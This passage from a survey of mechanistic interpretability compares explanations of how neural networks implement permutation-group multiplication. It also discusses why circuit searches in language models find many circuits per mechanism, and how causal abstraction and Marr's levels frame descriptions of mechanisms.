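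**Neurons.** Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices ρ(xy) almost exactly from the neurons' combined activity. The part of this activity that encoded the standard matrix for xy accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the relevant neurons, but removing it raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices, again except for the permutation's sign. Both findings can be true, because researchers can recover a matrix from many neurons together even if the network never multiplies matrices entry by entry.

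Removing everything outside the predicted representations left the loss unchanged or improved it. Similarly, when Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't follow cosets, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. Most of the same weights fit both descriptions, so neither ablation is evidence for one description over the other.

They also observed things that the matrix explanation doesn't predict. Besides the few distinct input values, they found that neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%, and that replacing ReLU with an absolute value reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

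The absolute-value result turned out to be weak evidence for cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, these networks have no exact cosets to use, yet every intervention changed performance in much the same way:

| Intervention | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
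|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |
| Replace ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Taking the absolute value also lowered the loss for modulus 53, from 0.071 to 0.0045. The results of these interventions could have contradicted the coset explanation. They were consistent with it, but that consistency does little to favor it over an alternative.

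### The vectors that both teams missed

Wu and colleagues agreed with both teams' findings about individual neurons, whose weights follow representations and are constant on cosets. But neither explanation covers how the neurons work together. The matrix explanation leaves out how ReLU neurons multiply matrices, and the coset explanation leaves out which value each coset should get and exactly how the output weights should vary.

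Both explanations had left out that each network learns a small set of vectors, which the representation's matrices permute. For S₄, the permutations of four objects, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Every matrix rotates or reflects the tetrahedron so that each corner lands on a corner. For the standard representation of S₅, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

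Let B be this set and a be a fixed vector that the network also learns. The circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair (b, b′) from B, and together these neurons compute

f(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU[b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′]

where the dot multiplies two vectors into a single number, which is larger the more closely they align. Inside the ReLU, the neuron compares two vectors from B by their height along a. One is the vector that x moves to b, and the other is the vector that y moves b′ to. If xy moves b′ to b, these are the same vector, so the heights cancel and the neuron is silent. If the neuron is active, xy doesn't move b′ to b, and the neuron lowers the logits of candidates that do.

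This description agrees with the coset explanation and supplies the values it left out. The numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the earlier example are the heights of five vectors along a. The weights are also combinations of the entries of ρ, as the matrix explanation requires. Wu and colleagues proved that a function has both of the older properties exactly when it has the form a · ρ(x)b, with b from a suitable set of vectors. For a single set of input weights, the new description is therefore equivalent to the two older ones combined. It adds information about how the weights fit together, namely that all neurons in a circuit share the same a, every pair has a neuron, and the input weights determine the output weights.

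### Why the right answer wins

Call the two vectors that a neuron compares c and c′. As b and b′ run through the whole set, so do c and c′, because x and y only permute the set. Rewriting the sum in terms of c and c′ gives

f(z) = −Σ (c · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′) × ReLU[a · (c − c′)]

Now x, y and z appear only in the combination g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, a permutation that leaves everything in place if and only if z = xy. The logit therefore depends only on how z differs from the right answer, so a circuit that gives the right answer for one pair x, y gives it for every pair.

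The tetrahedron shows why the right answer gets the highest logit. If its corners are one unit from the centre, c · c′ is 1 for identical corners and −⅓ for different ones. The sum then simplifies to a constant minus 4/3 of the total distance by which g moves corners upwards along a. If the corners are at heights 3, 1, −1 and −3, the constant is 20/3, and some of the logits are:

| What g does to the corners | Total upward movement | Logit |
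|---|---|---|
| Leaves all in place (z = xy) | 0 | 6.67 |
| Swaps the two highest | 2 | 4.00 |
| Swaps the highest and the lowest | 6 | −1.33 |
| Reverses the whole order | 8 | −4.00 |

If all the heights differ, every g that moves a corner must move at least one upwards, so every wrong answer gets a lower logit than the right one. Wu and colleagues proved that the right answer has the maximum logit for the standard representation and some others, but not for every representation.

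### The sign circuit

The sign representation needs only two neurons and the bias. Together they compute

sign(z) − sign(z) × ReLU[sign(x) − sign(y)] − sign(z) × ReLU[sign(y) − sign(x)]

At most one of the ReLUs is active at a time, and together they give the absolute difference between the signs. The output is therefore

sign(z) × (1 − |sign(x) − sign(y)|)

If x and y have the same sign, the difference is 0 and the bracket is 1; otherwise, the difference is 2 and the bracket is −1. In both cases, the bracket equals sign(x) × sign(y), so the output is sign(x) × sign(y) × sign(z). This output is 1 for candidates with the same sign as xy and −1 for the others.

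This circuit halves the number of candidates from 120 to 60, and another circuit has to choose among the remaining 60. The two earlier teams already agreed about the sign. The sign's matrices are single numbers and its cosets are the even and odd permutations, so multiplying matrices and combining cosets are the same operation.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted to test how complete an explanation was, as well as whether it was compatible with the data. They used *compact proofs*, a method that one of them, Jason Gross, had developed with others. Researchers write a program that takes a network and an explanation of it and returns a minimum accuracy that is guaranteed even if the explanation is wrong. A program that always returns 0% is valid but useless, while one that tries all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding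 of the network. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee a figure close to the true accuracy with less computation than trying every pair.

For the vector-set circuit, the program works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network. One question is enough, because the margin is the same for all of them.
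3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

On 100 networks trained on S₅, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. The saving would be greater for larger groups. These times don't include finding the vectors in each network, which took several attempts. The guarantee still holds, because the program checks whatever explanation it receives.

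The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for all of them, and Wu and colleagues got no useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either. The coset result is weaker evidence against the coset explanation than it looks, because the researchers had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. A low guarantee may therefore mean only that the program was poor, whereas a high one is strong evidence for the explanation.

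### The networks that the circuit doesn't explain

All 100 networks were about 100% accurate, so the low guarantees reflect gaps in the explanation rather than mistakes by the networks. In 45 of the 100, the researchers found that the weights departed from the circuit in at least one of two ways:

- The vector a differed between neurons. The logits then no longer depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, and checking one question isn't enough. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, so training may have settled on a worse solution.
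- Some pairs (b, b′) had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as neurons approximate an integral in modular addition.

The average guarantee was close to zero for these 45 networks and 91.7% for the other 55, so about ten networks showed neither departure but still had guarantees below 95%. The circuit was less common in networks trained on other groups. The same departures appeared in 48% of networks trained on S₄ and 78% of those trained on A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects.

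This is why Wu and colleagues claim only a step towards unification. Where the circuit is complete, it absorbs both earlier explanations, because it predicts that the weights concentrate on representations and are constant on cosets, and it also shows how the neurons combine. But the older descriptions apply to more networks, since all the S₅ networks they examined had both of these properties, including those that departed from the circuit.

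### What later work adds

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, go further and describe the two approaches as unified. Their theory of how networks learn to multiply longer sequences produces neurons with weights of the form a · ρ(x)b, which they consider essentially equivalent to the vector-set claim. However, this form alone doesn't produce cosets, because the coset half of the explanation also requires the set of vectors to be small. Applying all 120 permutations to any vector gives a set that S₅ permutes, but for most vectors in the standard representation, that set has 120 members and the weights have no coset structure.

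*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains more of the representation half. The researchers studied networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. They proved that training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation or, in some groups, to that representation and a paired version of it. The weights take the same form as in the vector-set circuit, and the output weights align with the product of the input weights. The theorem doesn't establish that the vectors form a small set. The researchers proved perfect accuracy only for groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, under some further conditions. They also tested a 21-element group in which the order does matter.

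Representations may also help to explain multiplication modulo n, which isn't a group operation, since some numbers have no inverse. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) found that a transformer trained on this task appears to divide the numbers into classes and use a separate version of the representation mechanism in each. Modulo 6, for example, 2 and 4 form a small group in which 4 is the identity. These local versions explain much, but not all, of the network's logits.

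### Which representations does a network learn?

The vector-set circuit also suggests why networks learn some representations more often than others. A complete circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, so larger sets cost more. For S₅, the costs are:

| Representation | Dimensions | Vectors in smallest set | Neurons for a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2, using the special circuit |
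| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Five-dimensional, first | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Five-dimensional, second | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

Chughtai and colleagues found that, across 50 networks, the sign and standard representations were the most common and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Wu and colleagues point out that the order of frequency matches the order of set size. The match is less informative for the other three representations, which networks learned about equally often. The second five-dimensional representation would also need more than the 128 neurons in the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, so a network of that size could learn it only with an incomplete circuit.

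Theories of training instead emphasise the number of dimensions. Marchetti and colleagues predict that networks which start with very small weights learn lower-dimensional representations first, especially when multiplying long sequences. He and colleagues found that in very wide networks, more neurons settled on higher-dimensional representations, which start with a larger share of the random initial weights. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the first concerns the order of learning and the second concerns the share of neurons. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that researchers can still find out which representations a network learns only after training it. Dimension alone can't explain why the standard representation is more common than its product with the sign, since both have four dimensions. Their smallest vector sets do differ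 in size, with five members for the standard representation and ten for the product.

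## When two circuits look different, are the mechanisms different?

The two explanations of permutation networks were different interpretations of the same weights. In language models, researchers usually infer two mechanisms from finding two circuits with different heads or connections. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a search can find many different circuits for one mechanism. A circuit it finds can also combine several mechanisms.

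### Counting explanations in tiny networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria for a good explanation single out one explanation. They trained small networks on logic functions such as XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two input pairs that give 1.

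Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for an exhaustive search of its circuits. They searched in two directions:

- **Circuit first.** They listed every part of the network that computes XOR perfectly on its own, then every way of assigning logic gates to its neurons that fits their activity. There were 85 such circuits, with an average of 536 assignments each.
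- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. A match had to behave as the algorithm predicts when they intervened on those neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

These counts overstate the number of rival algorithms, because the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a separate explanation. But the network passed the test for two different algorithms, so passing can't show which one it uses.

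As the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. Choosing the simplest explanation did not identify a single one.

Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations too. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

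### Twenty circuits for the name task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 Small. Their method learns an on–off switch for each of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, favouring circuits that answer correctly with few connections. To find a second circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first.

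On the name task, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Both gave the right name on every prompt with all other connections set to zero. The circuits from twenty such searches had only 11 connections in common, although they averaged 99.6% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for the task are active in the model at once. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because a circuit that works alone may not work the same way inside the full model. For example, the smallest circuit they found chooses the right name 86.7% of the time on its own. It has three connections, which lead from the input to the first feed-forward block, from there to the OV circuit of head 10.7, and from the head to the output.

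That is surprising, because head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the correct name's score in the full model. A likely explanation is that the chain sends nothing to the head's QK circuit, so the head attends equally to every position. It then suppresses "John" twice and "Mary" only once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If so, the chain solves the task with a shortcut that the head doesn't use in the full model, where it attends mainly to "Mary".

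Circuits also vary less when they have to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to give the right answer with circuits that had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair shared 6.4% of their combined connections in the first group and still only 34% in the second.

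They also proved that circuits with little overlap can give the same answers. The proof leaves out layer normalisation and assumes that each connection contributes a roughly fixed amount to the output. With enough connections, the contributions of many different subsets then add up to nearly the same total. This helps explain why searches find so many circuits, but it doesn't show that the model uses each of them as a separate mechanism.

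### Circuits for rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model had to copy the target, as an induction head would. The researchers divided the words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They matched word lengths across bands and used only lower-case words.

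They searched for circuits with ACDC, a program that tries removing each connection and leaves it out if the model's predictions barely change. It removes a connection by replacing its signal with the one from a prompt without the repetition. They ran it on five Pythia models under five conditions, with three sets of prompts for each combination, which gave 75 circuits.

At first, the circuits seemed to specialise. In every model, circuits from the same condition overlapped slightly more than circuits from different conditions. The share of connections found in all five conditions fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest, as if larger models had more circuitry for particular kinds of word.

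To test this, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, then added those found in only one condition. Additions specific to rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, these additions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in the condition they came from and by 73.3 points in the others. Across the five models, the benefit in other conditions was 81–97% as large as in the original one.

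Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections found in all five recovered only 14–71%, depending on the model. Counting only the connections found in all five would therefore have missed most of what the circuits share.

Much of the variation came from the search itself. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same condition, yet those circuits did equally well on one another's prompts. When two routes can do the same job, ACDC can remove either, and small differences in the prompts may determine which one remains.

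Circuits didn't always perform as well on words of a different frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the common-word circuits. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, and circuits again worked well across conditions. This makes a general difference between rare and common words unlikely.

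The way researchers evaluate a circuit can make it appear nearly complete when it is missing most of what it needs. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search removed. When Makou and colleagues evaluated the connections common to all conditions this way, accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest than when they kept only the selected connections.

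### One circuit for several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to assume that one circuit represents one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They combined addition problems with prompts that list which object is in which box and ask what one box contains, then searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit.

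| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. It mostly combines the other two, since 98% of its connections appear in at least one of them. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit has only one mechanism.

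The same could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the name task or changing which box the question asks about. They found a separate circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, comparing 136 pairs across three models. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 pairs, only one worked on the other's in 86, and neither did in seven.

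The seven failures, four from the name task and three from the box task, are the best evidence for different mechanisms. One-way success is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only partly overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that how much models rely on each retrieval mechanism depends on an item's position.

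The overlap between two circuits' connections poorly predicted whether they would work on each other's prompts. The median overlap was 54% for pairs in which each circuit worked on the other's prompts, 55% for pairs in which only one did, and 45% for pairs in which neither did.

To avoid mixing mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before searching for circuits. They estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer on each example, group examples with similar patterns, and find a circuit for each group. The method doesn't use labels for the task or variant each example comes from.

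The method completely separated clearly different tasks. Within tasks, it mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, but the resulting circuits clearly divided the prompts between them in only four of those pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The method can suggest where mechanisms might differ, but its groups still need testing.

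A finer search finds a separate circuit for each prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) started from the heads that affect the answer and asked why each head attends where it does. They split the head's QK matrix into separate directions, then looked for a small set of signals from earlier components, each along one direction, whose removal would stop the head from attending there. They repeated this for the heads that sent those signals, tracing the circuit back towards the input.

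On the name task, the circuits fell into families. In GPT-2 Small the families depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M on smaller changes in wording. The same heads could appear in different families but receive different signals, so a list of heads would not have shown the difference. When Franco and colleagues repeated the task in four languages, the model again reused components but often sent language-specific signals between them.

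The meaning of these signals is less certain. Short descriptions generated by a language model passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

The families may also explain why the three connections through head 10.7 seemed essential. When Chen and colleagues excluded those connections and searched for one circuit that did the whole name task, they couldn't find any with more than 80% accuracy. When they searched separately for each order of the names, they found small circuits that worked well without any of the three. The connections may have looked essential only because a single circuit had to cover both orders.

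### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to tell whether two models share a mechanism without first working out what it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition doesn't rely on a single circuit, which may fit many interpretations.

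They also define a distance between interpretations that aren't exactly equivalent. For each implementation of one, they find the closest implementation of the other, and the distance is the largest gap in either direction. Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, called Congruity, uses a sample:

1. Change parts of each model that lie outside its circuit. The resulting variants should still use the same mechanism.
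2. Measure how closely a linear transformation can convert one variant's internal vectors into another's.
3. Count how often a variant is closer to another variant of its own model than to a variant of the other model.

If p and q are the proportions from step 3 for the two models, the score is

1 − |p + q − 1|

When the models share a mechanism, a variant should be equally likely to be closer to either model. Both proportions are then about one half, and the score is close to 1. If variants are always closer to their own model, both proportions are 1 and the score is 0.

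Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose mechanisms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six algorithms as transformers, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 variants of each. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely related two algorithms were.

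They then applied the method to the name task in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 Small and Medium and a different one across the Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a much larger one.

The case study is weaker evidence than the test with known algorithms. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and tokenizers, which could make their internal vectors differ even if the mechanism were the same. A better test would include two models from one family that are known to use different mechanisms. The method also needs a circuit to determine which parts it can safely change, so its result could depend on which of many possible circuits the search found.

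Sun and Toneva prove upper and lower bounds on the distance between two interpretations, based on how similar the models' internal vectors are. The upper bound becomes less informative when an interpretation is so broad that very different networks can implement it. In the extreme case, "the network gives the right answer" would fit every accurate network without explaining how any of them works.

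### Evidence for one mechanism or two

The most direct test is to run each circuit on the other's inputs. If both work, that is evidence of a shared mechanism only if the test would have detected two separate ones. Makou and colleagues checked this by training ten small transformers to follow two rules, with a token at the start of the prompt indicating which to use. Under the first rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token after it. Under the second, it had to ignore the rest of the context and answer from a memorised table.

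Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, the researchers confirmed that the rules used different components. Ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the feed-forward blocks there did the reverse. They then searched for circuits in these six models in the same way as before:

| | Rare and common words | Two rules |
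|---|---|---|
| Average overlap, same condition | 38–79% | 79% |
| Average overlap, different conditions | 37–76% | 21% |
| Benefit of condition-specific connections in other conditions, relative to their own | 81–97% | −6% |

The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when the difference is this large. They could still miss a subtler difference, such as two routes that use the same connection at different positions in the prompt, because ACDC keeps or removes a connection at all positions. Circuits can also carry over because they contain general-purpose components. Li and Subramani found this even for unrelated tasks, so the tests also need a comparison task on which the circuit should fail.

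A second test is to swap internal states between conditions. If two conditions use the same mechanism, a state from one should work in the other. Makou and colleagues took the state at the last token of a prompt with rare words and inserted it into a prompt with common words, and vice versa. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and swaps between conditions worked about as well as swaps within the same condition.

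However, these swaps worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer, so two mechanisms that reach the same answer by different steps could both pass the test. Swapping an earlier state would be more informative, as when Wang and colleagues changed the signal that determines which name the name movers avoid. For the families of name-task circuits, researchers could take the signal a head receives when the names are in one order and insert it into a prompt with the other order.

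Selective ablation can provide positive evidence that two behaviours have different mechanisms. Ideally, removing one set of components damages only the first behaviour and removing another set damages only the second, as in the models with two rules. If the sets overlap, as induction heads and function-vector heads sometimes do, researchers have to account for the shared components.

The method of ablation also matters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons that seemed to help Qwen3-0.6B answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The values were nearly constant across questions, so the model needed the neurons'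 usual output, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

Yavuz then used questions with an intermediate step, such as which city is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Replacing the values of 12 neurons with their values from a question about the country itself could make a model answer "France" instead of "Paris". Across three models, such replacements made the intermediate answer score higher than the final one in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 and found that in 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do this alone.

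Those subsets may be parts of one mechanism rather than two. The effects of the neurons roughly added up, so each subset may contribute enough to the same sum to change the answer. Alternative subsets were also more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, since a smaller effect is then enough to change it.

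## At what level of abstraction should a mechanism be described?

Two sets of neurons that feed the same sum count as two mechanisms if we list the neurons, but as one if we list only the sum. Disagreements about how many mechanisms a model has are therefore partly about how much detail to keep. A description that includes every weight applies to only one network, while one that gives only the task applies to every network that can do it but doesn't explain how any of them does it.

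### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed sorting descriptions of any information-processing system into three levels. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply them to language models:

- The *computational* level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be.
- The *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps that produce or approximate the solution.
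- The *implementation* level covers how physical parts carry out those steps. In a neural network, the parts are neurons and weights.

One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level, it does arithmetic, which is why the total doesn't depend on the order of the items. It could add the prices by several methods, and carry out any of them with gears or transistors. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that "computational" is a confusing name for the top level, because that level describes the system's goal.

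A description at that level can still lead to sharp predictions, even without any knowledge of the model's heads. Language models learn to predict text, so they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. Ku and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, a number that appears less often in writing.

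Circuit explanations don't fit neatly into one level. Ku and colleagues list induction heads under implementation, and *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) does the same with work on modular arithmetic. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places the aims of mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level. Either classification is defensible, because a sentence like "this head attends to the token after an earlier match" describes both a part of the network and a step in the algorithm. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between these two levels.

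### One head at four grains

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small has at least four descriptions, each of which could be wrong in a different way. The last one concerns *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the tokens it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time.

| Description | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The full set of weights | The head's exact output for any vectors it receives | Only an error in copying the weights |
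| "Lowers the indirect object" | In sentences like the one about John and Mary, removing the head raises "Mary" relative to "John" | Sentences of this kind where the head favours "Mary" |
| "Suppresses predicted copies" | In any text, the head attends to earlier tokens that the model is predicting, and lowers their logits | A change in the prediction that leaves the head's attention unchanged |
| "Improves calibration" | Without the head, the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well | Calibration that stays the same or improves without the head |

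The weights are about 200,000 numbers. They describe this head exactly, but they don't apply to any other head, and researchers have to run them to learn anything from them.

Head 10.7 is a counterexample to the second description, because it slightly favours "Mary" when researchers ablate the name movers. The third description at least predicts that suppression will weaken in this case.

"Improves calibration" covers the most text but is the least specific description. It doesn't specify which token the head will attend to, or even whether the head will raise or lower the model's confidence, since that depends on whether the model was already too confident. The suppressing head in the list-sorting network raises confidence and head 10.7 lowers it, yet both could improve calibration. This description and the third could both be true, because the head could improve calibration by suppressing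 copies.

The descriptions in the table mostly become less detailed from top to bottom, but the third, copy suppression, is more detailed than the second, "lowers the indirect object". Copy suppression applies to far more text, and it also specifies what triggers the head and where the head attends. An explanation can therefore become more general without becoming vaguer.

Each description also needs its own kind of evidence. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an unsigned online guide, warns that researchers often find a head by patching, name it after its apparent function, and then describe the model as performing that function. Patching supports only the claim that the head matters. The guide rates the evidence for the name-task circuit as strong at the implementation level and moderate at the algorithmic level. It considers the computational level untested,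 because the circuit might solve a broader problem, such as working out whom a phrase refers to. The guide makes a similar mistake when it treats the 76.9% figure for copy suppression as a share of prompts rather than a share of the head's average effect.

### Where does the shared algorithm for modular addition belong?

McCracken and colleagues proposed the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as the common algorithm for modular addition. It could seem to belong at the computational level, because it explains why a few frequencies are enough for any network that uses it, much as aerodynamics explains why wings of many shapes can produce lift.

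The problem is to add a and b modulo n, and a table of all the answers would solve it. The theorem rules out the table and specifies a procedure in which waves of several frequencies narrow down the answer. It therefore describes an algorithm, though it leaves many details open.

McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a network of linked points by visiting all the neighbours of the starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Programmers can store the list of points in different ways and end up with very different machine code, but the method is the same. The comparison is a little generous. Breadth-first search fixes the order of the visits, so anyone watching a program run could tell whether it follows the method. The theorem, however, doesn't specify how a network combines a and b, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ.

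Both could therefore be algorithms in Marr's sense, one coarse and one fine. Marr's three levels don't separate them, and Ku and colleagues note that other cognitive scientists have proposed dividing the algorithmic level further. Researchers can't say whether networks learn one algorithm or several until they specify a level of detail, but they can test a description at any given level of detail.

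### A test for simplified descriptions

*Causal abstraction* is a formal version of such a test. Let L be the network and H a simpler model with variables that people can understand. A map τ translates each state of L into a state of H, and a map ω translates each intervention on L into an intervention on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

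On the left, researchers intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then run the simple model. Both procedures must give the same result.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have used on children and chimpanzees. Given two pairs of objects, the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The simple model has three steps:

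1. B₁ is true if the first two objects match.
2. B₂ is true if the last two match.
3. The answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ are the same.

A small hand-built network receives the objects as numbers, and its first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The neurons h₁ and h₂ are equal only if x₁ = x₂, so the map τ sets B₁ to true when they are equal. It sets B₂ from h₃ and h₄ in the same way. For the input 5, 5, 7, 2, the four neurons have the values 0, 0, 5 and 0, so B₁ is true and B₂ is false. The network outputs "no".

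If we now replace h₃ and h₄ with their values from an input whose last two numbers match, h₃ and h₄ both become 0 and the network's answer changes to yes. The corresponding intervention in the simple model sets B₂ to true, and the answer is also yes.

This swap is activation patching, also called an *interchange intervention*. When the match isn't perfect, researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the simple model predicts.

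Trained networks rarely sort their variables into separate neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and others found no groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂ in a network trained on this task. They found a match only after rotating the space of a layer's activity, so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions. Researchers also have to specify which part of the network holds which variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this can remain unsettled even when a network and a simple model agree under every intervention.

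If a coarse description is an abstraction of a finer one, both are true of the network, and researchers can choose between them based on what they want to predict.

### When every algorithm fits

The definition puts no limit on how complicated the map τ can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

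- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer has a different state for each input, so no information is lost.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network does the task correctly.

The theorem's conditions are mild. It holds because, if a layer's state identifies the input, a complicated enough function can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and pick a state that leads to the required output. The function then performs the computation that researchers would credit to the network. Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that fit one network, but this problem is worse because there is no way left to rule out any candidate algorithm.

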